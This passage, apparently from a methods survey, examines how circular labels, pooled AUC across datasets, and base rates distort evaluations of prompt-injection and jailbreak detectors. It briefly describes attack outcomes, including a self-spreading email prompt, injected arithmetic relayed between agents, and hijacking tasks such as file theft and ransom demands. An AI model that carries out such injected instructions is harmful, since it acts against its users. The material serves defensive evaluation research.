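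The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its extreme cases require very inaccurate labels. In this construction, half the proxy labels must be wrong for the true AUC to be 0.5, and all of them must be wrong for it to be 0. The theorem does show that a high proxy AUC can't be trusted without knowing something about the labels.

Even a rough label error rate gives a useful lower bound on the true AUC of a detector that has an AUC of 1 against the labels. Such a detector correctly orders every pair in which both labels are correct, so its true AUC is at least the share of attacks with correct labels times the share of benign items with correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong in each class, the bound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With the error rates of HarmBench's classifier from the table above, the bound is about 0.82.

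Xiao also gives a bound that doesn't need a perfect proxy score. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of scores. Let ε₊ be this distance between the scores of true attacks and the scores of items labelled as attacks, and let ε₋ be the same for benign items. Then

$$|\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{proxy}}| \le \min\{1,\ \varepsilon_+ + \varepsilon_-\}.$$

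If the distances are 0.05 and 0.03 and the proxy AUC is 0.95, the true AUC is at least 0.87. Estimating the distances requires independent labels for at least a sample of the items.

### DonkeyRail

Xiao's practical example is DonkeyRail, the text-similarity detector with phrase-based labels. It grew out of research on Morris-II, a prompt that spreads between email assistants by getting each one to copy it into its replies. DonkeyRail compares a reply with ten retrieved emails using three measures of text overlap (BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR). It takes the highest value of each measure and combines the three into one score. A high score suggests that the reply copied text from the emails.

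The labels also depended on copying, because the code that generated the data checked each reply for a fixed role-play phrase and treated the phrase as a sign of infection. In four of the five available files that contain positive examples, the phrase appears in every positive and in no negative. In the fifth, a file of jailbreaks, only 86 of 1,579 positives contain the phrase, so those labels must have another origin.

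On the original test set of 2,995 replies, where every label matches the phrase rule, DonkeyRail's AUC is 0.998. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags all 1,495 positives and 29 of the 1,500 negatives. (The published false-positive rates were slightly off for an unrelated reason. The code interpolated between thresholds instead of counting the flagged items, and for one simpler variant it reported 50% where the count gives 1.5%.)

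Xiao then scored outputs from the three-agent email relay, where an attack counts as working if the next two agents carry out the planted sum on new ticket numbers. The two rounds used the same 72 attacks, and all the working outputs came from one model, gpt-6-luna.

| DonkeyRail's AUC | Earlier round | Main round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working against failed attack outputs | 0.790 | 0.716 | 0.761 |
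| Working attack outputs against legitimate replies | 0.408 | 0.644 | 0.527 |

An operator would care more about how well DonkeyRail separates working injections from legitimate replies, and it does that barely better than chance. At the 0.5 threshold in the main round, it missed 8 of the 19 working injections and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. One missed output scored only 0.013, yet the next agent received ticket 812170 and printed 812177, and the agent after that also added seven to its own number.

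Of the 70 false alarms, 68 came from requests to quote an email or reuse a template, and none came from ordinary acknowledgements. Quoting and template reuse made up half of the legitimate requests, probably more than in a normal mailbox, so 70 out of 192 doesn't predict the false-positive rate in use. Xiao also tried a higher threshold, at which the detector flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. At that threshold, it caught only one of the 19 working injections and still flagged 15 of the 192 test replies.

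Xiao argues that the gap between an AUC of 0.998 and one of 0.761, or even 0.527, does not measure how much circular labels inflated the score, because the attacks, the models and the legitimate requests all changed along with the labels. The two kinds of label also cannot be compared on the same outputs. The old replies have no behavioural labels, so their behavioural AUC is unknown. None of the new outputs contains the role-play phrase, so the phrase rule would label all of them benign and the proxy AUC is undefined. The new test is also narrow, because its 32 working outputs come from 25 attack texts that all use the same arithmetic trick. The case does show that the AUC of 0.998 on phrase labels did not predict how DonkeyRail would do on this test.

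### Labels from outside the team

In *AuditRepairBench*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested one frozen detector on three sets of cases, each less under the developers' control than the one before. The detector assesses software agents rather than attacks. When an agent chooses among several fixes it has written for a bug, the detector estimates whether the choice relies on information from the program that will later grade the fix. Such reliance makes leaderboard positions unstable when the grader changes.

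| Source of the cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| 80 cases built by altering agents' source code | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| Five held-out categories that the maintainers took from public code | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| 79 cases found by two separate annotator groups and labelled by a fourth party | 0.83 ± 0.03 |

The two groups had no access to the detector's code, weights or thresholds. Hu and colleagues argue that the score would have dropped further if the detector had only learned the developers' patterns, and an AUC of 0.83 on outside cases is respectable. They describe the loss as about 0.06 to 0.08 per step, but the last step, from 0.88 to 0.83, is only 0.05, and the intervals around those two values overlap. The clearest result is the drop of 0.13 between the developers' cases and the outsiders' cases.

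We don't know how much of this drop comes from the labels. The outside groups also found three kinds of reliance that were missing from the original 80 cases, so the items may have been harder. As with DonkeyRail, separating the two explanations would require labeling the same items both ways.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* also makes it possible to check whether a judge does better on a dataset built by its own makers. Two of the paper's six judges have such a dataset. The makers of JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores each answer, built JailbreakQR from 400 prompt-response pairs. The makers of JailMeter, which first extracts the relevant parts of a response, built JailMeter-Eva from 330 responses, none of them refusals. People labelled both datasets.

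| | JailbreakQR accuracy | JailbreakQR F1 | JailMeter-Eva accuracy | JailMeter-Eva F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| StrongReject | 89.5% | 89.8% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

JADES and JailMeter show no consistent advantage on the datasets from their own papers. JADES ranks first on both datasets. Its accuracy lead over StrongReject is slightly larger on its own dataset (2.8 points against 2.2), but its F1 lead is larger on the other (4.3 points against 2.7). JailMeter does not reach the top three even on its own dataset, JailMeter-Eva, where HarmBench's classifier is third.

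This is mildly good news, but it concerns only the loosest tie between a detector and its labels, a shared definition of success. The labels came from people, so no judge was tested against its own verdicts. JADES and JailMeter also ran on the study's shared underlying model and may behave differently in their released versions. On JailMeter-Eva, 2.2 points is about seven responses.

### The case for model-made labels

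People can't label everything. For C-SafeQA, a panel of models judged far more responses than the experts could review. In *AuditRepairBench*, labelling 1,200 test runs by hand took about 700 hours. The automated score predicted shifts in outside rankings about as well as the human labels did (a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.68) and cost a fifth as much.

Models can also apply one written rule to every item, while human annotators differ. The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81, which is strong but well short of 1. A fixed rule is especially useful for comparing detectors on one dataset, because labeling errors unrelated to the detectors' scores don't change their true ranking. But a model that mislabels one kind of item will probably do so every time, and a detector can learn the same mistake.

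LLM judges sometimes agree closely with people. In *HALP* (2026), a study of hallucinations in models that read images, a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. The six or so disagreements are too few to show whether the judge errs more in one direction. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared a GPT-5-mini judge with human labels on 1,853 answers and found 95.3% agreement, after discarding 147 answers on which the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. In 83 of the roughly 87 disagreements, the judge marked a correct answer as wrong, typically because the answer was hedged or incomplete. If these errors were unrelated to a detector's scores, they would lower a true AUC of 0.95 only to about 0.91. But a detector that treats hedging as a sign of error would make the same mistakes as the judge, which could raise its measured AUC instead.

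Relabelling sometimes changes the results. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed items from two hallucination datasets on which GPT or Gemini disagreed with the original label. The models' accuracy was consistently higher with the new labels. As in *AI Security Leaderboard*, part of the increase comes from the procedure, because nobody reviewed the items on which both models agreed with the original label.

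In another case, relabelling made little difference. *The Alignment Tax* (Mingyi Liu, 2026) used a model's uncertainty about each next word to detect its wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Replacing a word-overlap rule with a Llama judge raised the share of answers marked correct from 25.9% to 54.6%, but the AUC rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The result supports automatic labels less than it appears to, because an AUC this close to chance has little room to fall. If the Llama judge's labels were correct and the errors in the word-overlap labels were unrelated to the detector's score, *a* + *b* = 0.28 would be enough to lower the AUC from 0.599 to 0.571. The same errors would lower an AUC of 0.95 to 0.82.

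## How can a pooled AUC differ from the AUC in every dataset?

A pooled AUC can mislead even if every label is correct. A detector that can't tell attacks from benign items in any dataset can get a pooled AUC of 0.90 and outscore a detector that does well in every dataset. This happens because AUC compares pairs of one attack and one benign item, and merging datasets adds pairs in which the two come from different datasets.

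### Counting the pairs

Suppose dataset *d* has $P_d$ attacks and $N_d$ benign items, and the totals over all datasets are *P* and *N*. Let $A_{de}$ be the AUC for attacks from dataset *d* against benign items from dataset *e*, so $A_{dd}$ is the AUC within dataset *d*.

The pooled AUC compares a random attack with a random benign item from the merged collection. The attack comes from *d* with probability $P_d/P$, and the benign item comes from *e* with probability $N_e/N$. The draws are independent, so

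$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_d \sum_e \frac{P_d N_e}{P N}\, A_{de}.$$

The pooled AUC is therefore an average of the within-dataset and cross-dataset AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs used to compute each. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in medical data, gives the same formula for two groups of patients.

Suppose datasets A and B have 1,000 items each, with 900 attacks in A and 100 in B. The detector scores items at random within each dataset but always scores items from A higher than items from B.

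| Attack from | Benign item from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90,000 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| A | B | 810,000 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.810 |
| B | A | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.000 |
| B | B | 90,000 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The products add up to a pooled AUC of 0.90. If the detector instead scores every example in B higher than every example in A, the 1 and the 0 swap and the pooled AUC is 0.10.

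A working detector might have an AUC of 0.80 in both datasets. If its scores for attacks have the same distribution in A and B, and its scores for benign items do too, all four AUCs in the table are 0.80, and so is the pooled AUC. Ranking by pooled AUC therefore puts this detector below the useless one.

A working detector can also have an offset, meaning that it generally gives higher scores to one dataset than to another. The table below shows the effect of an offset of one standard deviation, assuming that scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread. The last column repeats the calculation with attacks making up half of each dataset.

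| Detector | AUC in A and in B | Pooled AUC, base rates 90% and 10% | Pooled AUC, both base rates 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, always scores A higher | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Useless, always scores B higher | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Working, no offset | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Working, A one standard deviation higher | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Working, B one standard deviation higher | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

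An offset can raise the pooled AUC much only if the base rates differ. With equal base rates, a useless detector stays at 0.50 and a working one loses a little, because the offset lowers its AUC on one kind of cross-dataset pair more than it raises it on the other. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the general case, in which a model can rank well within every cluster of data and still have a lower global AUC because its scores are inconsistent between clusters.

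### Seventeen datasets, 2% of the pairs

In the example, 82% of the pairs were cross-dataset pairs, even with only two datasets. If *K* datasets have the same size and base rate, only 1/*K* of the pairs lie within a dataset, so the within-dataset share falls as a benchmark adds datasets. Single-class datasets lower it further because they have no pairs of their own.

Fomin lists the size of each of the 17 datasets and its share of attacks, rounded to a whole percentage. The six datasets with both classes contain about 26,000 attacks and 15,000 benign items. The six attack-only datasets add 23,120 attacks, and the five benign-only datasets add 40,922 benign items. In total, the datasets contain about 49,100 attacks and 55,900 benign items, which form about 2,746 million attack-benign pairs.

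Four of the mixed datasets are prompt collections that Fomin calls jayavibhav, safeguard, qualifire and deepset. Within the six mixed datasets, the numbers of pairs, in millions, are roughly:

- jayavibhav: 5,000 × 5,000 = 25.0
- safeguard: 2,471 × 5,765 = 14.2
- BIPIA: 14,295 × 705 = 10.1
- qualifire: 2,000 × 3,000 = 6.0
- WildJailbreak: 2,011 × 199 = 0.4
- deepset: 202 × 344 = 0.07

These add up to about 56 million pairs, or 2% of the total. The rest are cross-dataset pairs.

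| Attack from | Benign item from | Pairs (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed dataset | The same dataset | 56 | 2% |
| A mixed dataset | Another mixed dataset | 334 | 12% |
| A mixed dataset | A benign-only dataset | 1,063 | 39% |
| An attack-only dataset | A mixed dataset | 347 | 13% |
| An attack-only dataset | A benign-only dataset | 946 | 34% |

These counts are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but rounding could not turn 2% into a large share. If a classifier improved from chance to perfect separation within all six mixed datasets while its cross-dataset AUCs stayed the same, its pooled AUC would rise by only about 0.01. Fomin's pooled AUC of 0.912 therefore contains almost no information about whether the classifier can separate attacks from benign items of the same kind.

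Cross-dataset pairs have some use, because a detector should score a HarmBench request higher than an everyday question from Dolly. But a detector can order such a pair correctly just by recognising the datasets. It may also order a cross-dataset pair wrongly for reasons unrelated to attacks, for instance if it gives high scores to all emails.

### Scores from different classifiers

Fomin's pooled AUC also merges scores from 17 different classifiers, each trained without the dataset it was tested on. Every cross-dataset pair therefore contains scores from two classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from the other.

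In an extreme case, pooling scores from different classifiers can give an AUC of 0 where classifiers that have learned nothing should get 0.5. Suppose a classifier learns nothing from the text and scores every item with the share of attacks in its training data. There are ten attacks and ten benign items, and each item gets its score from a classifier trained on the other nineteen. Leaving out an attack leaves nine attacks among nineteen items, so the attack scores 9/19, or 0.47. Leaving out a benign item leaves ten attacks, so the benign item scores 10/19, or 0.53. Every attack scores lower than every benign item, so the pooled AUC is 0.

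Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, found a milder version of this bias in simulated eye-tracking data. They divided the participants into ten folds and tested each fold with a classifier trained on the other nine. When the data contained no signal, the AUC computed within each fold averaged 0.50 to 0.51. In an earlier run that pooled the scores from all ten folds, the AUC averaged 0.43 to 0.44 when each participant had only one label, and 0.39 when one class was also much rarer than the other. The folds in the earlier run also had less even class proportions, so pooling was not the only difference between the runs.

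When every participant had both labels, the pooled AUC in that run was 0.49 to 0.50, so the bias depends on how the labels are grouped. A participant with only one label resembles a single-class dataset, and Fomin's benchmark has eleven single-class datasets. Leaving out an attack-only dataset removes its attacks from the training data, which tends to lower the scores the classifier gives those attacks in testing.

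Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove much of this bias. But the best threshold still varied widely across the left-out datasets. That variation may come partly from differences between the datasets and partly from differences between the classifiers. The pooled AUC of 0.912 could therefore be too low or too high. A fixed detector such as Llama Guard doesn't have this problem, because all its scores come from one model.

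### The AUC paradox in mammography

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, named the effect the AUC paradox. They trained a model to find breast cancer on exams from a US university and a UK screening database. The US test set had 11,593 screening exams with 102 cancers, a prevalence of 0.9%. The UK test set had 1,880 exams with 590 cancers, or 31.4%, because that database has a much higher share of cancers than a screening population. The model's AUC was 0.838 on the US exams, 0.892 on the UK exams and 0.945 on both together.

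In the merged test set, 77% of all pairs combine a UK exam with cancer and a cancer-free US exam, while 1.5% combine a US exam with cancer and a cancer-free UK exam. The model tended to give UK exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer, and the AUCs for these two kinds of pair differed by 0.367. Together with the published AUCs and exam counts, this gap implies an AUC of about 0.98 for the common kind and about 0.61 for the rare kind.

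Tsue and colleagues then changed the training to make the country less useful as a clue. They first drew cancers and cancer-free exams equally from both datasets. They then also removed diagnostic exams, which show cancer more often than screening exams because doctors order them to follow up a suspicion.

| Training data | AUC, US | AUC, UK | AUC, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
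| Drawn equally from both datasets | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Drawn equally, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The AUC rose in both countries at each step, but the pooled AUC fell. Anyone who chose among the three models by pooled AUC would pick the one that did worst in each country. The US figures are uncertain because they are based on 102 cancers.

To find out when the paradox occurs, Tsue and colleagues simulated pairs of datasets with the same AUC. The first dataset always had 20% positives and no offset. For the second, they varied the prevalence from 10% to 99% and the offset from zero to large. When the second dataset had higher scores, the pooled AUC was too high if that dataset also had a higher prevalence, and too low if it had a lower prevalence. In one example, both datasets had an AUC of 0.70, the second had 80% positives and a very large offset, and the pooled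 AUC was 0.85. This is close to the 0.86 that the formula gives for two datasets of equal size with a complete offset. The simulation assumes normally distributed scores, which real models may not produce, but the formula doesn't need this assumption.

Scores can be offset between datasets even when the pooled AUC doesn't exceed the separate AUCs. The last model in the table tended to give higher scores to exams from the newer of two scanner types. For US exams, its AUC was 0.925 on the older scanner type and 0.860 on the newer one. The pooled AUC was 0.882, which looks like an ordinary average of the two.

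### The same effect in other data

A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC in every group even when the score doesn't come from a trained model. In *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data*, Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025) constructed a square map in which points lie evenly within each half but more densely in one half than in the other. They used horizontal position as the score for predicting where points occur. It had an AUC of 0.73 over the whole square but 0.47 and 0.50 within the halves. (The example's caption gives 0.67, 0.48 and 0.51.) They treat this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

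A second example uses real data on gold deposits in Western Australia. Gold there tends to lie near geological faults, and distance to the nearest fault predicts the deposits with an AUC of 0.89 over the whole mapped area. But no known deposit is more than 17.9 km from a fault, while some of the land is over 100 km from one. When Baddeley and colleagues considered only land within 20 km of a fault, the AUC fell to 0.79, and within 5 km it was 0.66. Much of the original AUC therefore came from ruling out land far from any fault, where nobody would have looked for gold.

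A detector's AUC can rise for the same reason. Adding thousands of everyday questions to a test on injected emails would probably raise the pooled AUC, because a detector can easily score most injected emails higher than a request for a recipe. The detector would be no better at telling injected emails from clean ones.

The effect also appears when language models are used as judges. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet's scores separated right from wrong answers to factual questions when it couldn't see the correct answer. The AUC was 0.855 across all questions, but 0.735 when right and wrong answers were compared only within the same question. The two differ because right answers come mostly from easy questions, and a judge can give higher scores to answers on easy questions. Even a judge that scored answers by the question's difficulty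 alone could get a pooled AUC above 0.5. On research mathematics, where the judge was close to chance, the two AUCs were nearly the same (0.457 and 0.489).

Pooling datasets that are easy to tell apart doesn't always change the AUC much. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier to recognise which of three mammography datasets an image came from, and its average AUC was 0.9998. They also trained classifiers to find suspicious exams, taking all the normal exams from one Canadian screening programme and adding abnormal exams from the other datasets. A classifier could have done well on the merged test sets just by recognising which exams came from the other datasets, yet the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653, compared with 0.620 to 0.644 for the same classifiers on the Canadian exams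 alone.

This is surprising, since every exam from the added datasets was abnormal and information about its origin was available to the classifier. The result at least shows that separable datasets are not enough to prove that a pooled AUC is inflated, and that the cross-dataset AUCs are needed as evidence.

### Comparing only within datasets

The simplest remedy is to compute an AUC within each dataset, which leaves out the cross-dataset pairs. An offset then has no effect, because adding the same amount to every score in a dataset doesn't change their order. Chen and colleagues prove this for their comparison within questions. The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order of scores within each dataset.

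If someone needs a single number, the within-dataset AUCs still have to be averaged, and researchers use different weights. Chen and colleagues weight each question by its number of pairs, as Mozaffari and Nadi do with their folds. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, weights clusters of patients with similar diagnoses by their number of cases. A third option is to weight by the number of attacks. For Fomin's six mixed datasets, the choice makes a large difference:

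| Dataset | Weight by pairs | Weight by items | Weight by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 18% | 37% | 55% |
| jayavibhav | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| safeguard | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| qualifire | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| WildJailbreak | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| deepset | under 1% | 1% | 1% |

Weighting by pairs gives more weight to large, balanced datasets. WildJailbreak has about as many attacks as qualifire but gets almost no weight because it has so few benign items. A macro average would give each of the six datasets 17% of the weight.

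The average of the within-dataset AUCs, weighted by attacks, is the area under a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, apart from the treatment of ties. The biostatisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe developed this method, and here the covariate is the dataset. For each attack, we compute the share of benign items in the same dataset that score at least as high. If 4 of 200 benign emails score at least as high as an injected email, the value for that email is 0.02, so a threshold set at its score would also flag 2% of the benign emails. The height of the curve at an FPR of 2% is the share of all attacks with a value of 0.02 or less. The curve therefore gives the overall TPR when an operator sets a separate threshold for each dataset so that all datasets have the same FPR.

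None of these averages covers Fomin's eleven single-class datasets. Computing AUC within each dataset also doesn't remove every shortcut. Tsue and colleagues trained a model on images that showed only the text markers at the edge of a mammogram. It reached an AUC of 0.691 on the US data, where images without markers showed cancer about twice as often as images with them. A dataset of attacks can contain similar subgroups, for example if most of its attacks come from one website.

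Shuffling the labels within each dataset is a quick way to check how much of a pooled AUC comes from differences between the datasets. Mozaffari and Nadi did this for a classifier that used the spread of programmers' eye movements over the screen to predict whether they would answer a question about a program correctly. The classifier's AUC was 0.72. Most of the wrong answers were about one of the two programs, whose code had a different shape on the screen. When they shuffled the right and wrong answers within each program, the AUC still averaged 0.71.

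Even for a detector without an offset, the pooled AUC after shuffling is not always 0.5. In the example with datasets A and B, the working detector without an offset drops from 0.80 to 0.69. Its AUC stays above 0.5 because A contains more attacks, so items from A score higher on average. The drop from the original value is more informative than the shuffled value, and it is zero for the useless detector, whose pooled AUC stays at 0.90.

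### Looking at the cross-dataset AUCs

Within-dataset AUCs can also miss a serious fault in a detector. Suppose a detector separates attacks from benign items perfectly in two datasets, chats and emails, but scores every benign email higher than every chat attack. Both within-dataset AUCs are 1, but an operator who uses a single threshold for both datasets must either miss all the chat attacks or flag all the benign emails.

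The cross-dataset AUCs reveal this fault. Fairness research uses the same kind of AUC to compare groups of people. As *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* explains, Kallus and Zhou introduced the cross-group AUC (xAUC), the probability that a random positive case from one group scores higher than a random negative case from another. If the xAUC is high in one direction and low in the other, the model gives one group higher scores. In the chat and email example, the AUC is 1 for email attacks against benign chats and 0 for chat attacks against benign emails.

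Borkan and colleagues used a shorter version for classifiers of toxic comments, with two cross-group AUCs for each group. Applied to attack datasets, the first would compare one dataset's benign items with the attacks from all the others. A low value means that a common threshold will tend to produce false alarms on that dataset. The second would compare that dataset's attacks with the benign items from all the others, and a low value suggests that a common threshold will tend to miss those attacks.

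A single-class dataset can also get an AUC if it is paired with another dataset, as when HarmBench attacks are compared with Dolly questions. That AUC depends heavily on the choice of benign dataset, so it describes the pair and not HarmBench alone. Fomin's benchmark has twelve datasets with attacks and eleven with benign items, which gives 132 attack-benign pairings, and only six of these are within a single dataset.

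### When pooling is right

An operator who uses one threshold for all traffic needs scores that are comparable across sources. The detector needs to score an email attack above a benign chat, for example, but a within-dataset AUC doesn't measure whether it does. If the merged test set has the same mix of attacks and benign items from each source as the traffic, the pooled AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attack from that traffic above a random benign item.

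Even the detector that only recognises which dataset an item comes from can be useful if the traffic really consists of source A, with 90% attacks, and source B, with 10%. Flagging everything from A catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 10% of the benign items, so the pooled AUC of 0.90 is correct. But an operator who knows where each item comes from could do the same without a detector, or could set a separate threshold for each source, in which case the within-dataset AUCs matter more.

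The condition about the mix is hard to meet with public attack datasets. Their base rates mostly reflect what their makers decided to collect, and real traffic doesn't consist of HarmBench requests and Dolly questions in Fomin's proportions. The mix can have a large effect on the pooled AUC. In the mammography results, if the UK exams had the same cancer prevalence as the US exams, and the AUCs within and between the countries stayed the same, the original model's pooled AUC would drop from 0.945 to about 0.83, slightly below its AUC in either country.

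Tsue and colleagues prefer separate results even when the difference in prevalence is real. In their US example, the cancer rate was 0.9% in screening exams and 10.2% in diagnostic exams. One of their models had an AUC of 0.861 on screening exams, 0.862 on diagnostic exams and 0.903 on the two pooled together. They argue that separate results are less likely to hide a shortcut. This is a good reason to report the separate AUCs, but it doesn't make the pooled AUC wrong for a clinic that ranks both kinds of exam on one list and sees them in the same proportions as the pooled data.

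The case for reporting each dataset's results separately is stronger for attack detectors than for mammography, because attackers can choose where to attack. If they moved from source A to source B until both had the same base rate, the pooled AUC of the detector that only recognises which dataset an example came from would fall from 0.90 to 0.50.

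## What can a pooled attack success rate, precision or F1 score hide?

ASR, precision and F1 avoid the main problem with a pooled AUC because they don't use cross-dataset pairs. But all three are ratios of counts, and a researcher can change those counts a lot without changing the model or the detector.

### The mix of datasets

A pooled ASR is a weighted mean of the ASRs on the individual datasets. If dataset *d* supplies $n_d$ of the *n* attempts, then

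$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}\,\mathrm{ASR}_d.$$

A pooled attack success rate weights each dataset's rate by its share of attempts, and these shares can differ between two systems even if both face the same datasets. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on each system.

| | Successes on the hard set | Successes on the easy set | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
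| System 2 | 450 of 900 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |

System 2 has a lower ASR on both sets, but its pooled ASR is three times as high because 90% of the attempts against it came from the hard set. This is another case of Simpson's paradox.

To standardise the two ASRs, we apply the same dataset weights to both systems. Weighting the datasets equally gives an ASR of 35% for System 1 and 27.5% for System 2. Any other shared weights would also favour System 2, because it is safer on both sets. The choice of weights matters more when neither system is safer on both. If System 2 had an ASR of 15% on the easy set instead of 5%, its standardised ASR would be lower than System 1's only if the hard set had more than a third of the weight. The separate ASRs would then be more informative than any standardised figure.

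Unequal shares arise easily. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants tried to make 13 models carry out 37 unwanted behaviours. The organisers hid the models' names to reduce selection bias, but participants could presumably still spend more attempts on some behaviours than on others. Researchers also use different parts of the same dataset. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues list evaluations with only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and say that researchers often don't document how they chose the prompts.

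An equally weighted mean still depends on which datasets are included. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their own small guard model for Russian and English with 34 others on nineteen groups of datasets. Their model ranked third by the geometric mean of the group scores, but fifth without the three groups they had built themselves and used during development.

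An average over tasks can also hide how much harm each success would do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tested how often injected instructions could hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) gives an average success rate of 57% over five tasks an attacker might want done. The mildest was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to steal and delete the user's largest files and then demand a ransom.

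Some tasks succeeded far more often than the 57% average and others far less. Running a malicious script often succeeded and would have serious consequences. Data theft succeeded less often but would also do serious damage. A harmless email counts as much as a ransom demand in the average, so a developer could lower the figure just by stopping the harmless emails. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

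A pooled attack success rate also depends on which attacks it includes. In AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded against this agent 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which red-teamers had developed for this model, succeeded 81% of the time. The mean of 46% understates the risk from an attacker who knows both attacks and would use the stronger one.

### Base rates

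Precision depends on the base rate, as it did for the different versions of BIPIA. With a base rate of *π*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Taking the harmonic mean of this and the TPR gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi}.$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that flags everything.

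| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.923 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.766 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.263 | 0.020 |

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 items include 100 attacks and 9,900 benign items. The detector catches 90 attacks and raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 flags are correct.

The F1 of this one detector ranges from 0.263 to 0.945, so a higher F1 on one dataset doesn't mean that a detector works better there. At a base rate of 90%, flagging everything gives a slightly higher F1 than the detector does.

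Even when two detectors are tested on the same dataset, the base rate can determine which has the higher F1 score. Suppose one detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and a more cautious one has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%. The cautious detector has the lower F1 at a base rate of 50% (0.819 against 0.923) but the higher F1 at a base rate of 1% (0.520 against 0.263).

This also happens with real data. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard on 345 harmful Russian prompts and 4,234 benign ones. They also report results for a subset with the same harmful prompts but only 450 benign ones, chosen to match the harmful prompts' topics.

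| | 450 benign prompts | 4,234 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| FPR | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| False alarms | 24 | 69 |
| F1 | 0.946 | 0.889 |

The extra benign prompts were easier, so the FPR fell by more than two thirds. The F1 also fell, because false alarms nearly tripled while the number of attacks stayed the same.

Low base rates also make precision sensitive to small changes in the number of false alarms. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same guard on 945 model replies, only 61 of them harmful, with two versions of their test software. One version produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the other, which lowered precision from 69% to 57%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the same error rates would have given precisions of 97% and 95%.

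On a dataset that contains only attacks, precision is 100% for any detector that flags at least one of them. F1 then depends only on the TPR and is higher than the TPR unless the detector catches every attack. In one such dataset, the guard caught 142 of 156 injection attempts, for a TPR of 91% and an F1 of 0.953. Oblakov and colleagues point out that a rule that flags everything would get an F1 of 1. A mean F1 over many datasets therefore rewards overflagging if some of them contain no benign items.

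### The unit of counting

A researcher can also change the base rate without adding or removing data, by changing what counts as one item. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied published results for TS-Guard, a guard model that checks each step of an agent before it runs. The test data were 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions had 7.3 steps on average and the 125 benign ones had 1.6, so harmful interactions had much more weight when every step counted equally.

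They recalculated the scores with equal weight for every interaction. The TPRs and FPRs in the table follow from the accuracies they published. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and 1 − FPR.

| | Equal weight per step | Equal weight per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 72% | 37% |
| TPR | 97% | 97% |
| FPR | 46% | 42% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
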